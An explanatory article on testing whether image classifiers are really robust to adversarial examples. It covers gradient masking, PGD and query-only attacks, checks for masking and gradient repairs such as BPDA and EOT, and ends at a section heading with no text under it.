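# Testing a defended model when its gradients cannot be trusted: decision-based and zeroth-order attacks

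## What a robustness test measures and how gradients mislead it

An image classifier computes a score for each possible class from a picture's pixel values and returns the class with the highest score. Small changes to the pixels, often too small for a person to notice, can make it return the wrong class. An input changed in this way, within a limit agreed beforehand, is an *adversarial example*. In a robustness test, the tester tries to turn each test input into an adversarial example and counts how many the model still classifies correctly. Most tests use the derivative of the model's error to guide this search. Some defended models still have adversarial examples but have derivatives that don't lead the search to them, so a tester who relies on derivatives will find none and may report that the model is robust. Attacks that use only the model's outputs can search without derivatives.

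Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term "adversarial example", observed that the field has no standard definition of it. He prefers a broad one that takes in any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake. A test needs a narrower definition that a program can check, and Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give one. Let $g_k(x)$ be the score for class $k$, and let $x_{\text{orig}}$ be an input that the model correctly assigns to class $c$. Then $z$ is an adversarial example if

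$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x_{\text{orig}}, z) \leq \epsilon, \qquad z \in \mathcal{D}.$$

Here $d$ is a distance, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of valid inputs (for images, pixel values between 0 and 1), and $\epsilon$ is the *perturbation budget*. For images the usual distance is $\ell_\infty$, the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, allows every pixel value to change by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. The definition assumes the budget is small enough that every input within it has the same correct label as the original.

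*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attack. It depends on the attack as much as on the model. Anyone can verify an adversarial example by running the model on it and measuring its distance from the original input. But if the attack fails, the input counts as robust even though an adversarial example may exist. Robust accuracy under any particular attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, which is the share of inputs with no adversarial example within the perturbation budget.

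### Following the gradient

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the search as a maximisation: among all permitted changes, find the one that makes the model's loss largest. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, most often the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. PGD climbs it in steps:

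$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\, \text{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

The original input is $x$, its correct label is $y$, and the model's weights $\theta$ stay fixed. The candidate after $t$ steps is $x^t$, and the attack starts from $x$ itself or from a random point inside the budget. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value rises. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, so each pixel value moves up or down by the step size $\alpha$, or stays the same if its entry is exactly zero. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the permitted changes, and $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ projects the candidate back into the budget, which for $\ell_\infty$ means clipping each pixel value to within $\epsilon$ of its value in $x$. A single step of size $\epsilon$ from $x$ is an older attack,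 the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

PGD is attractive because one forward and one backward pass through the network give the derivative for every pixel value at once, and a 299 by 299 colour image has 268,203 such values. PGD also appears to search well when the gradient is sound. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack restricted to gradients would find much better maxima, though they allowed that isolated ones might exist.

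### What the attacker may see

A *threat model* states what the attacker may change and what the attacker may know. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists what a defender might reveal or withhold: the architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, the random choices made at test time, and query access that returns either scores or only the top label.

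The choice of attack depends mostly on the form of feedback the attacker can get. In the *white-box* setting, the attacker has the model's weights and code and can compute gradients. An attacker without them may still be able to send inputs and read class probabilities, loss values or *logits* (the raw scores before the model converts them to probabilities). Attacks that use these numbers are *score-based*. If the model returns only a label, the attack must be *decision-based*. Both kinds are *query-only*, meaning they never differentiate through the model.

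An attacker who can compute a gradient can also read the scores and the label, so a white-box tester who ignores the gradient is still within the threat model. A defence claimed to be robust in the white-box setting must therefore withstand query-only attacks too. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, arguing that a model is no more robust because generating an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. This is especially relevant to query-only attacks, which usually need far more runs of the model than PGD does.

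### Gradient masking

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term *gradient masking* for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. One example is replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example. A tiny change to the input almost never changes which example is closest, so the gradient is zero at almost every input.

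Athalye and colleagues use the term *obfuscated gradients* for masking that results from how a defence is built, rather than masking that a network develops during training. They distinguish three kinds.

*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong because the defence contains an operation with no usable derivative or because the arithmetic is unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the value exceeds; with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The row is constant between thresholds, so the derivative there is zero, and it jumps at each threshold. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, the designers' own attack left such a model with 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0% with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real encoding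 forwards and differentiates through a smooth stand-in. Gradients can also be masked unintentionally. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) points out that rounding in a heavily quantized network, which stores its numbers at low precision, has a derivative of zero almost everywhere.

*Stochastic gradients* come from randomness at test time. One defence randomly resizes and pads each image before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random draw is correct for that draw but may be useless for the next. The designers' strongest attack used a small fixed set of resizings and left the model with 32.8% accuracy. Averaging the gradient over fresh draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT), reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

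*Vanishing or exploding gradients* appear when a defence chains many computations together. PixelDefend uses a generative model to make an image more like the training data, step by step, before classifying it. The chain rule multiplies one factor for every step. A hundred factors of one half give about $10^{-30}$, while factors above one make the product blow up. The PixelDefend paper claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary network, at a perturbation size of 0.031, and Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 9%.

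Seven of the nine defences they examined, all from one 2018 conference, relied on obfuscated gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of the robustness literature, still lists gradient masking as an unsettled problem. It cites incorrect gradients through diffusion-based purification, which cleans images with a newer type of generator.

### Obscurity: the part of the risk that an attack misses

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put a quantity on the gap between what a test reports and what is true. Write $\ell_\theta(z, y)$ for the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ at the point $z$ when the correct label is $y$. The model's true adversarial risk is its average loss when the worst point within the budget takes the place of each input $x$:

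$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{z:\, d(x,z) \leq \epsilon} \ell_\theta(z, y)\Big].$$

Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so a tester substitutes the point that some attack $f$ happens to return and obtains $\hat{L}(\theta, f)$, the risk measured against $f$. The model's *obscurity* to that attack is the difference:

$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f).$$

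If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, then $\hat{L}$ is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong under the attack, and $1 - \hat{L}$ is the robust accuracy. An attack that stays within the budget cannot cause a higher loss than the worst point there, so obscurity is never negative.

If an attack leaves a model with 75% accuracy, the true risk is at least 0.25. The result doesn't show how much risk the attack missed (the obscurity). That could be anywhere from 0 to 0.75, so the true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 75%. Uesato and colleagues measured 75% accuracy when they tested PixelDefend with adversarial images made for the undefended network. When they then attacked the whole defended system with SPSA, a zeroth-order attack (one that estimates a gradient from differences between outputs), accuracy dropped to about 10%. The obscurity to the first attack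 was therefore at least about 65 percentage points.

A defence can look robust even when it doesn't mask its gradients. A denoising network that had won a competition for defences kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against adversarial images made for the undefended model. Its gradients were good, so plain PGD through the denoiser and classifier together reduced accuracy to 0%.

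Athalye and colleagues observe that one working attack is enough to show that a defence can be bypassed, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A failed attack is evidence of robustness only if there is separate reason to think it would have found adversarial examples had they existed. Similar results from a second attack can provide such a reason. Uesato and colleagues tested a network trained on PGD examples, which kept 47% accuracy under the gradient attack PGD and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of the images. Uesato and colleagues called this evidence "far from conclusive", which seems right, since two attacks may miss the same adversarial examples. A mathematical certificate gives stronger evidence, but most models don't have one. For one classifier of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein cite a proven lower bound of 93.32% on robust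 accuracy, and their own attacks left 93.96%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.64 points.

Testers without one can at least use attacks that fail for different reasons. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack suite runs three gradient attacks and Square Attack, a score-based random search with 5,000 queries per input. The gradient attacks are a self-tuning PGD on the cross-entropy, the same PGD on a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled, and FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label. AutoAttack counts an input as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

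On 48 of 49 deterministic models, this combination gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and on 13 of them the drop exceeded ten points. The results for four CIFAR-10 models, from Mądry and colleagues, Atzmon and colleagues (2019), Pang and colleagues (2020) and Xiao and colleagues (2020), show how much measured robustness can depend on the attack. All figures are percentages at a budget of about 0.031.

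| Model | No attack | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, rescaling-proof loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

On the Mądry model, the gradient attacks give very similar results and Square Attack is the weakest of the four, as is usual when gradients are sound. On the Xiao model, FAB fails on every input, and Square Attack comes closest to the combined result.

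### Why the outputs still reveal the errors

The Atzmon row has a simple explanation, and it separates the gradient from the errors about as cleanly as one could wish. Write $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ for its probability. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x \text{CE} = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i.$$

Multiplying every logit by a large constant doesn't change the label of any input, because the highest logit stays the highest. But it pushes $p_y$ toward 1 and the other probabilities toward 0, which shrinks each coefficient in the formula, and limited numerical precision then rounds the gradient to exactly zero. Croce and Hein found that the gradients of the Atzmon model were almost all zeros. When they divided its logits by a constant, PGD began to work. The two versions of the model assign the same label to every input, so they have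 the same adversarial examples, and masking only made those examples harder for PGD to find.

Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, describe a model that reports "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". Its owner changes it to report only the most likely class, "airplane". This removes the gradient, but the model still classifies all the same images as cats.

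A query-only attack can exploit this because it compares outputs at inputs a finite distance apart, whereas a derivative describes an infinitesimal neighbourhood. Under the ten-level thermometer encoding, for example, the derivative at a pixel value of 0.68 is zero. But raising the pixel by 0.03, within a budget of 0.031, takes it past the threshold at 0.7, so the encoding gains a one and the scores can change. JPEG compression, another defence with no usable derivative, failed against the same kind of attack. Uesato and colleagues ran SPSA on the whole model, compression included, and reduced its ImageNet accuracy to 0%, while adversarial images made for the uncompressed model had left 15%. On PixelDefend, they reduced accuracy to 10% using outputs alone, close to the 9% that Athalye and colleagues reached by repairing the gradient.

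Comparing outputs does not always give the attacker useful information. If the cross-entropy rounds to exactly zero at two neighbouring inputs, their difference is also zero, and the attacker needs the logits instead. A search can also run out of queries. The 0.00 in the Pang row shows that every input has an adversarial example within the perturbation budget, but Square Attack, with its 5,000 queries, still left the model with 35.82% accuracy.

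## Checking whether the gradients can be trusted

A tester can predict how certain comparisons between attacks should turn out without knowing the true robust accuracy. A different outcome means that an attack is not working properly. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) collects seven signs of such failure from earlier guidance on robustness tests. Most of them reduce to five comparisons.

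### Five comparisons to run in order

The tester first removes the limit on the perturbation. Accuracy should fall to zero, because the attack can turn any image into any other, including one that the model assigns to a different class. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 255/255 imposes no limit. If the model still classifies some inputs correctly, the attack has missed adversarial examples that must exist, and the tester should find out why before relying on its results at smaller budgets.

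The tester then gives the attack more steps at the intended budget. Accuracy should fall or stay level, provided the attack keeps any adversarial example it finds along the way. If accuracy is still falling, the attack needs more steps before its result is informative. If accuracy rises, the extra steps are undoing earlier progress. Level accuracy could mean that the model is robust, or that its gradient is zero and PGD never moves from its starting point.

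The third comparison is between PGD and the single-step FGSM. PGD can adjust its direction after every step, so it should reduce accuracy at least as much as FGSM does. If FGSM reduces accuracy more, either the later gradients point the search in the wrong direction or the tester has chosen a bad step size.

The next step is to run a query-only attack at the same budget. This attack uses less information than PGD, so it should find fewer adversarial examples. If it finds clearly more, as Square Attack did on the Atzmon, Pang and Xiao models, the model's gradients are probably masked. But a query-only attack with too few queries can find fewer than PGD even when the gradients are masked. Boenisch and colleagues also list a variant that uses adversarial images made for a similar substitute model. If these images fool the tested model more often than a direct attack does, its gradients are suspect.

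Finally, the tester repeats the gradient attack over a range of budgets. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so the true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. If the measured accuracy rises, the attack is failing at the larger budget. Accuracy should also fall fairly steadily, although a flat stretch sometimes has a harmless cause.

### Ballot bubbles: masking without a defence

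Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained undefended classifiers, including a ResNet-20, to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. They trained one copy of the ResNet-20, a common type of convolutional network, on plainly filled and plainly blank bubbles, and another on the same images plus 423,703 artificial ambiguous marks. They then attacked 1,000 bubbles that the model had classified correctly, half of them filled. The table gives the remaining accuracy in per cent. APGD is the self-tuning PGD from AutoAttack.

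| Training images | Attack and loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ambiguous marks | FGSM, cross-entropy | 72.1 | 75.1 | 66.8 | 65.2 | 64.2 | 48.0 |
| | PGD, cross-entropy | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| | APGD, cross-entropy | 16.8 | 30.4 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| | APGD, logit difference | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
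| Plain bubbles only | FGSM, cross-entropy | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 92.4 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| | PGD, cross-entropy | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| | APGD, cross-entropy | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| | APGD, logit difference | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 92.1 | 50.0 | 0.0 |

On the copy trained with ambiguous marks, PGD left accuracy at 16.6% even with an unlimited budget, which should have reduced it to zero. APGD got weaker as its budget grew. On the other copy, neither PGD nor APGD fooled the model on a single bubble at any budget, while FGSM reduced accuracy to 0%.

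The cause was rounding, as in the Atzmon model. The ResNet-20 turns its two logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. For one filled mark, the logits were 49.218 and −48.582. The probability of the wrong class was then about $3 \times 10^{-43}$, which is below the smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic stores at full precision, and it was rounded to zero. The probability of the right class was rounded to exactly 1. Both coefficients in the cross-entropy gradient, $p_y - 1$ for the right class and $p_i$ for the wrong one, were therefore zero, and so was the gradient at every pixel. PGD uses only the sign of each entry, so even a gradient of $10^{-16}$ would have been enough to change the image. A second, similar-looking mark had logits of 18.516 and −18.059. Its wrong-class probability was about $1.3 \times 10^{-16}$, so its gradient was not zero.

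A tester can check for zero gradients by recording whether the gradient's largest absolute entry is zero at each step. When Mahmood and colleagues did this on the copy trained on plain bubbles, all 1,000 bubbles had a zero gradient at PGD's first step. This makes FGSM's success on the same model hard to explain, since a zero gradient should have stopped it too.

Replacing the cross-entropy with the wrong class's logit minus the right class's logit, which involves no exponentials, repaired the attack. APGD then reduced the accuracy of the copy trained with ambiguous marks to 0% at a budget of 4/255. The other copy still kept 100% at 8/255, so it may well resist small perturbations. A failed comparison therefore shows a fault in the attack, but not whether the model is vulnerable at the budget that matters. On VGG-16, a larger network, APGD with the cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 0% at 64/255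 but left 45.3% at the unlimited budget of 255/255. The two losses gave almost identical results at budgets of 32/255 and below, so the failure at the unlimited budget had not distorted those results.

The study also found a real plateau in accuracy. A linear classifier trained with the ambiguous marks stayed at about 50% accuracy as the perturbation limit rose from 4/255 to 32/255, whichever loss the attack used. APGD had made it read every blank bubble as filled, but almost no filled bubbles as blank. Reporting accuracy separately for each class reveals this kind of plateau.

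### A step size that looks like masking

PGD can be a weaker attack than FGSM even on a model whose gradients are reliable. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, found this with a small, undefended neural network that classifies network traffic records as normal or malicious. They scaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1 and allowed perturbations of up to 0.30. They scored each attack by the model's average accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30, so a lower score means a stronger attack. Then they varied PGD's step size while keeping ten steps. The middle column below is calculated by multiplication.

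| Attack | Furthest it can move a feature | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | the full budget | 0.713 |
| PGD, steps of 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, steps of 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, steps of 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD, steps of 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| PGD, steps of 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

PGD seems to have done worse than FGSM because its steps were too small. Ten steps of 0.01 can change a feature by at most 0.10, so at larger budgets PGD cannot use all of the perturbation that FGSM uses in one step. PGD beat FGSM only at the two step sizes that could cover the full 0.30. Rajhans and Khawarev instead blame the projection back into the budget, which they think cancels PGD's progress on data scaled in this way, but small steps would have the same effect on images.

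One recommendation is to set PGD's step size to the budget divided by the number of steps. This helps, but PGD then reaches the edge of the budget only if every step moves a feature in the same direction. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) used 25 steps of a tenth of the budget each, which lets a feature reach the edge even if some steps reverse direction. A tester who finds that FGSM outperforms PGD should enlarge PGD's steps before suspecting the gradients. If PGD then outperforms FGSM, the step size was the problem.

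### Masked models that pass

Gomes ran most of these comparisons on 25 CIFAR-10 models. The table below shows six of them. Accuracy is in per cent, at a budget of 8/255 unless the column gives another. The last column is a measure of masking, from −1 to 1.

| Model | No attack | FGSM | PGD | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, unlimited | SPSA | AutoAttack | FGSM–PGD cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
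| Undefended ResNet-18 | 97.5 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.06 |
| Trained on PGD examples | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 39.0 | 27.5 | 0.72 |
| Trained on FGSM examples (16/255) | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.07 |
| Trained with clipped gradients | 93.0 | 54.0 | 11.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 41.0 | 0.0 | 0.12 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 4.0 | 73.0 | 39.0 | 0.45 |
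| Feature Scatter | 87.0 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 61.5 | 0.0 | 67.0 | 39.0 | 0.48 |

Feature Scatter, a published defence, passes almost every comparison. PGD beats FGSM, the unlimited attack reduces accuracy to zero, and accuracy falls as the budget grows. SPSA beats PGD by only half a point, which is negligible. Yet AutoAttack reduces accuracy to 39.0%, 28.5 points lower than PGD does. The model trained with clipped gradients does even better on the comparisons, since PGD beats SPSA by a wide margin, but AutoAttack breaks it on every image. Both models' gradients give PGD enough useful direction for the models to pass these comparisons, but PGD still misses most of the adversarial examples for Feature Scatter and some of them for the clipped model.

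The model trained on FGSM examples is more accurate under FGSM than with no attack, but PGD reduces its accuracy to zero. PGD therefore passes the comparison with FGSM, which is the correct result because PGD works on this model. A tester who had run only FGSM would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness. Gomes proposes treating a large gap between FGSM and stronger attacks as a warning. This would flag Feature Scatter, but also the undefended network, where accuracy under FGSM is 43.0% and PGD works well.

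A model can also pass the unlimited-budget test when its gradients are unreliable. Boenisch and colleagues trained classifiers of handwritten digits with differential privacy, a method that clips the training gradients and adds noise to them so that the model reveals less about any one training image. On three of these models, PGD stopped improving with more steps or larger budgets. Most of the gradients inside the networks were zero, and the rest were extremely large. The models still passed the test because the Carlini–Wagner attack, a gradient attack that minimises the size of the change instead of keeping to a budget, eventually succeeded on every image.

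The attack needed larger changes to fool these models than to fool the same network trained normally (1.34 to 1.82 in Euclidean distance, against 1.20), which made them look more robust. Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's output labels, indicated the opposite. Within a distance of 1, it fooled the three masked models on 80.7% to 95.3% of images and the ordinary network on 19.1%. An attack that succeeds when the size of the change is unlimited may still be poor at finding the small changes that matter in a robustness test.

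### Putting a number on masking

Gomes wanted measures that would show the degree of masking without the cost of a strong attack, and judged two of five to be the best. The *FGSM–PGD cosine similarity* compares the directions of the perturbations that the two attacks produce. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *PGD collinearity* applies the same idea to successive perturbations within one PGD run. If $p^{(i)}$ is the perturbation after step $i$ of $I$, it is the average over test images of

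$$\frac{1}{I-1}\sum_{i=1}^{I-1}\cos\left(p^{(i)}, p^{(i+1)}\right).$$

If either value is low, PGD has to turn away from its initial direction, so the gradient at the original image is a poor guide. Two other measures, the length of the gradient and the error of a straight-line prediction of the logit, tracked masking fairly well. The weakest measure compared the gradient at the image with the gradient at the nearest decision boundary.

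Nine published defences with no other sign of masking had cosines between 0.65 and 0.77, well above those of Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation. But a low cosine does not by itself show masking, because the undefended ResNet-18 scored 0.06, about as low as the model trained on FGSM examples. The cosine depends on how sharply the loss surface bends, and ordinary networks have sharply bending surfaces on which PGD can still increase the loss.

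Gomes adds that the values depend on the architecture, so a tester needs a trusted robust model of the same design for comparison, and that the measures are based on intuition and experiment and have no theoretical guarantee. The validation is also somewhat circular, because Gomes chose the measures by how closely they tracked the accuracy gap between FGSM and stronger attacks, including PGD, and a cosine between FGSM and PGD perturbations is bound to reflect some of that gap. The cosine is also of little use where PGD itself fails. If the gradient is exactly zero and PGD has no random start, both perturbations are zero and the cosine is undefined.

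### Plotting the loss

Plots can help a tester see what is wrong with a gradient. The simplest kind shows the loss at increasing distances from an image along the gradient direction. In Gomes's plots, the loss of an undefended model rises quickly and stays high, while that of a robust model rises slowly. For the models that mask their gradients from single-step attacks, the loss rises sharply very near the image and then drops, so a full-size step lands beyond the peak.

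A two-dimensional plot shows more. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, took one direction $d_1$ from an image $x$ towards a known adversarial example and a random direction $d_2$ at right angles to it, and plotted the loss at

$$x + \alpha d_1 + \beta d_2$$

for a grid of values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The defence in question processes images with random noise, and its surface was full of spikes. Fixing the random draws made the surface much smoother, which identified randomness as the main source of the spikes. A single plot covers only two of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image, however, and choosing $d_1$ in this way requires an adversarial example to begin with. A smooth plot is weak evidence that the gradients are sound.

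### The unit test: planting an adversarial example

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) change the model slightly so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example, then check whether the attack finds it. This removes the need to guess whether one exists. They call the procedure a *unit test*, after the small checks programmers run on individual pieces of code.

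1. Keep the trained network and its defence, but replace the last layer with a new one that has random weights. In practice, Zhang and colleagues give the new layer just two output classes.
2. Train the new layer so that every test input $x$ falls in one class and some nearby point $x'$, within the perturbation budget, falls in the other.
3. Run the attack from the original evaluation on this modified network.
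4. Count the inputs for which the attack finds an adversarial example.

The tester must also set the new layer's bias so that random search does not easily find inputs in the second class, because otherwise even a useless attack would pass the test.

The modified network's true robust accuracy is zero by construction, so any accuracy left after the attack is due to obscurity, which a tester cannot normally measure. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed the test, while stronger attacks that break those defences passed. Zhang and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere" and found a pass rate of only 60%.

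Failing the unit test shows conclusively that the attack is inadequate, but passing is weaker evidence that it works, because the planted example may be easier to find than the ones in the original model. Replacing the last layer can also remove the masking. In the ballot-reading ResNet-20, the gradient vanished because the last layer produced very large logits. A new last layer with smaller logits could restore the gradient, and PGD on the cross-entropy might then pass the unit test but fail on the real model. The unlimited-budget run and the count of zero gradients would still reveal the problem, because they use the unmodified model.

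## Choosing between a repaired gradient and a query-only attack

A tester who finds that a gradient attack is failing can repair the gradient or do without it. A repaired gradient usually gives the stronger attack, because it supplies a direction for every pixel value at once. To repair it, the tester has to read the defence's code, work out which part spoils the gradient and find a way round it. A query-only attack requires much less understanding of the defence, but usually many more runs of the model.

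Sometimes the tester has to use a query-only attack. An outside auditor of a commercial service may have access only to its outputs. A model may have no useful derivative and no smooth approximation close enough to supply one, as with many ensembles of decision trees. Or the comparisons may show clear signs of gradient masking, but the tester cannot tell which part of the defence causes it. If the tester can replace the masking part, average over it or remove it, a query-only attack is optional.

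To find the part responsible, the tester can disable the suspected parts one at a time by fixing the random draws, skipping the preprocessing, taking a plain average of an ensemble's outputs, or computing the loss from logits instead of probabilities. If PGD then succeeds, the disabled part was either masking the gradient or giving real protection. The tester can distinguish the two only by attacking the complete defence, so they should run every repaired attack on the unmodified model and then repeat the comparisons.

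| What stands in the way | Repair | Query-only attack |
|---|---|---|
| The tester can reach only outputs | None | Required |
| No useful derivative and no good smooth stand-in | None | Required |
| Masking is evident but its cause is unknown | None until the tester finds the cause | Required |
| Rounding, compression or another stepped operation | Differentiate through a stand-in (BPDA) | Optional |
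| Randomness at test time | Average over draws (EOT) | Optional |
| A long chain of computations | BPDA, or a change of variables | Optional |
| Very large logits | A loss computed from the logits | Optional |
| An awkward rule for combining predictions | Transfer from a simplified copy | Optional |

Even where it is optional, a short query-only run is a cheap check that the repair is complete.

Some gradient repairs take one line of code. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) adds a small random step before FGSM computes its gradient, which moves the starting point away from the rough loss surface around the image. The attack then does significantly better than plain FGSM at the same perturbation size.

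### Replacing the broken part

Many defences clean an image with some function $g$ before an ordinary classifier $f$ sees it, so the whole model computes $f(g(x))$. If $g$ has no usable derivative but changes the image only slightly, then $g(x) \approx x$, and the tester can treat $g$ as if it did nothing when computing the derivative. At a candidate image $\hat{x}$, Athalye and colleagues approximate the gradient by

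$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

Suppose a defence rounds a pixel value to the nearest tenth, and the loss is the square of the rounded value. A pixel at 0.52 becomes 0.5, so the loss is 0.25. The true derivative is zero. The simplest form of BPDA ignores the rounding on the backward pass and uses the derivative of the square at 0.5, which is 1. Because this is positive, PGD raises the pixel. With a budget of 0.031, the pixel can reach 0.551, which rounds to 0.6, and the loss rises to 0.36.

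This version works for reduced colour depth and for JPEG compression, where the output is an image much like the input. Thermometer encoding turns one number into ten, so the tester needs a different stand-in. In general, if layer $f^i$ of a network has no usable derivative, the tester finds a differentiable function $g \approx f^i$, runs $f^i$ on the forward pass and differentiates through $g$ on the backward pass. For a ten-level thermometer Athalye and colleagues used

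$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/10,\, 0),\, 1\big), \qquad k = 1, \dots, 10.$$

At a pixel value of 0.66, the stand-in's first six entries are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, and the last four are zero. Raising the pixel raises the first six at the same rate, so BPDA adds up the loss's derivatives with respect to those six entries. This sum leaves out the seventh entry, which would be the next to change in the real encoding, at 0.7. The gradient is therefore wrong in detail, but it was still good enough to leave the encoded model with 1% accuracy at a budget of only 0.015.

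The real defence has to stay on the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both directions, the attack failed completely on PixelDefend and was many times less effective on thermometer encoding. Such an attack optimises against a different model from the one under test. Even a correct BPDA attack often needs more steps than ordinary PGD, because its gradients are slightly inaccurate.

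When a defence runs a long optimisation loop $g$ on the input, the tester can sometimes avoid differentiating through it by changing variables. The tester writes the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is differentiable and the loop does not change its outputs, so $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$. The attack then searches over $z$.

### Averaging out the randomness

If a defence applies a random transformation $t$ to each image, drawn from a distribution $T$, the attack should increase the average loss over that distribution. EOT uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, and estimates it from $k$ draws at each step:

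$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L(f(t(x)), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)), y).$$

Suppose five draws give derivatives of 0.9, −1.1, 0.8, −0.2 and 0.6 for one pixel. Their average is 0.2, so the attack should increase the pixel's value. An attack that used one draw at random would move the pixel the wrong way two times in five.

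Stochastic activation pruning is a defence that switches off a random selection of a network's units on every run. Its designers tested it with one step along one random gradient. Athalye and colleagues fixed a division by numbers close to zero that made the gradient explode, then averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. A random model may classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so they also applied a stricter rule that counted an image as broken only if the model got it wrong in all ten runs. Under this rule, accuracy at 0.031 was still below 10%.

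With ten draws per step, the attack takes ten times as much compute. Over 100 steps, that is 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes per image, which is no longer negligible beside Square Attack's 5,000 forward passes. However, a query-only attack on a randomized model faces the same noise and may also need repeated queries.

An attack can combine BPDA and EOT. One of the 2018 defences rebuilds an image from patches of clean images, and a related one drops random pixels and fills them in again. Both operations are random and non-differentiable. The designers reported over 60% accuracy on ImageNet and thought it especially important that the attacker did not know the random draws. Athalye and colleagues averaged over the draws, treated the processing as the identity on the backward pass, and reduced accuracy to 0%.

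### Attacking a simplified copy

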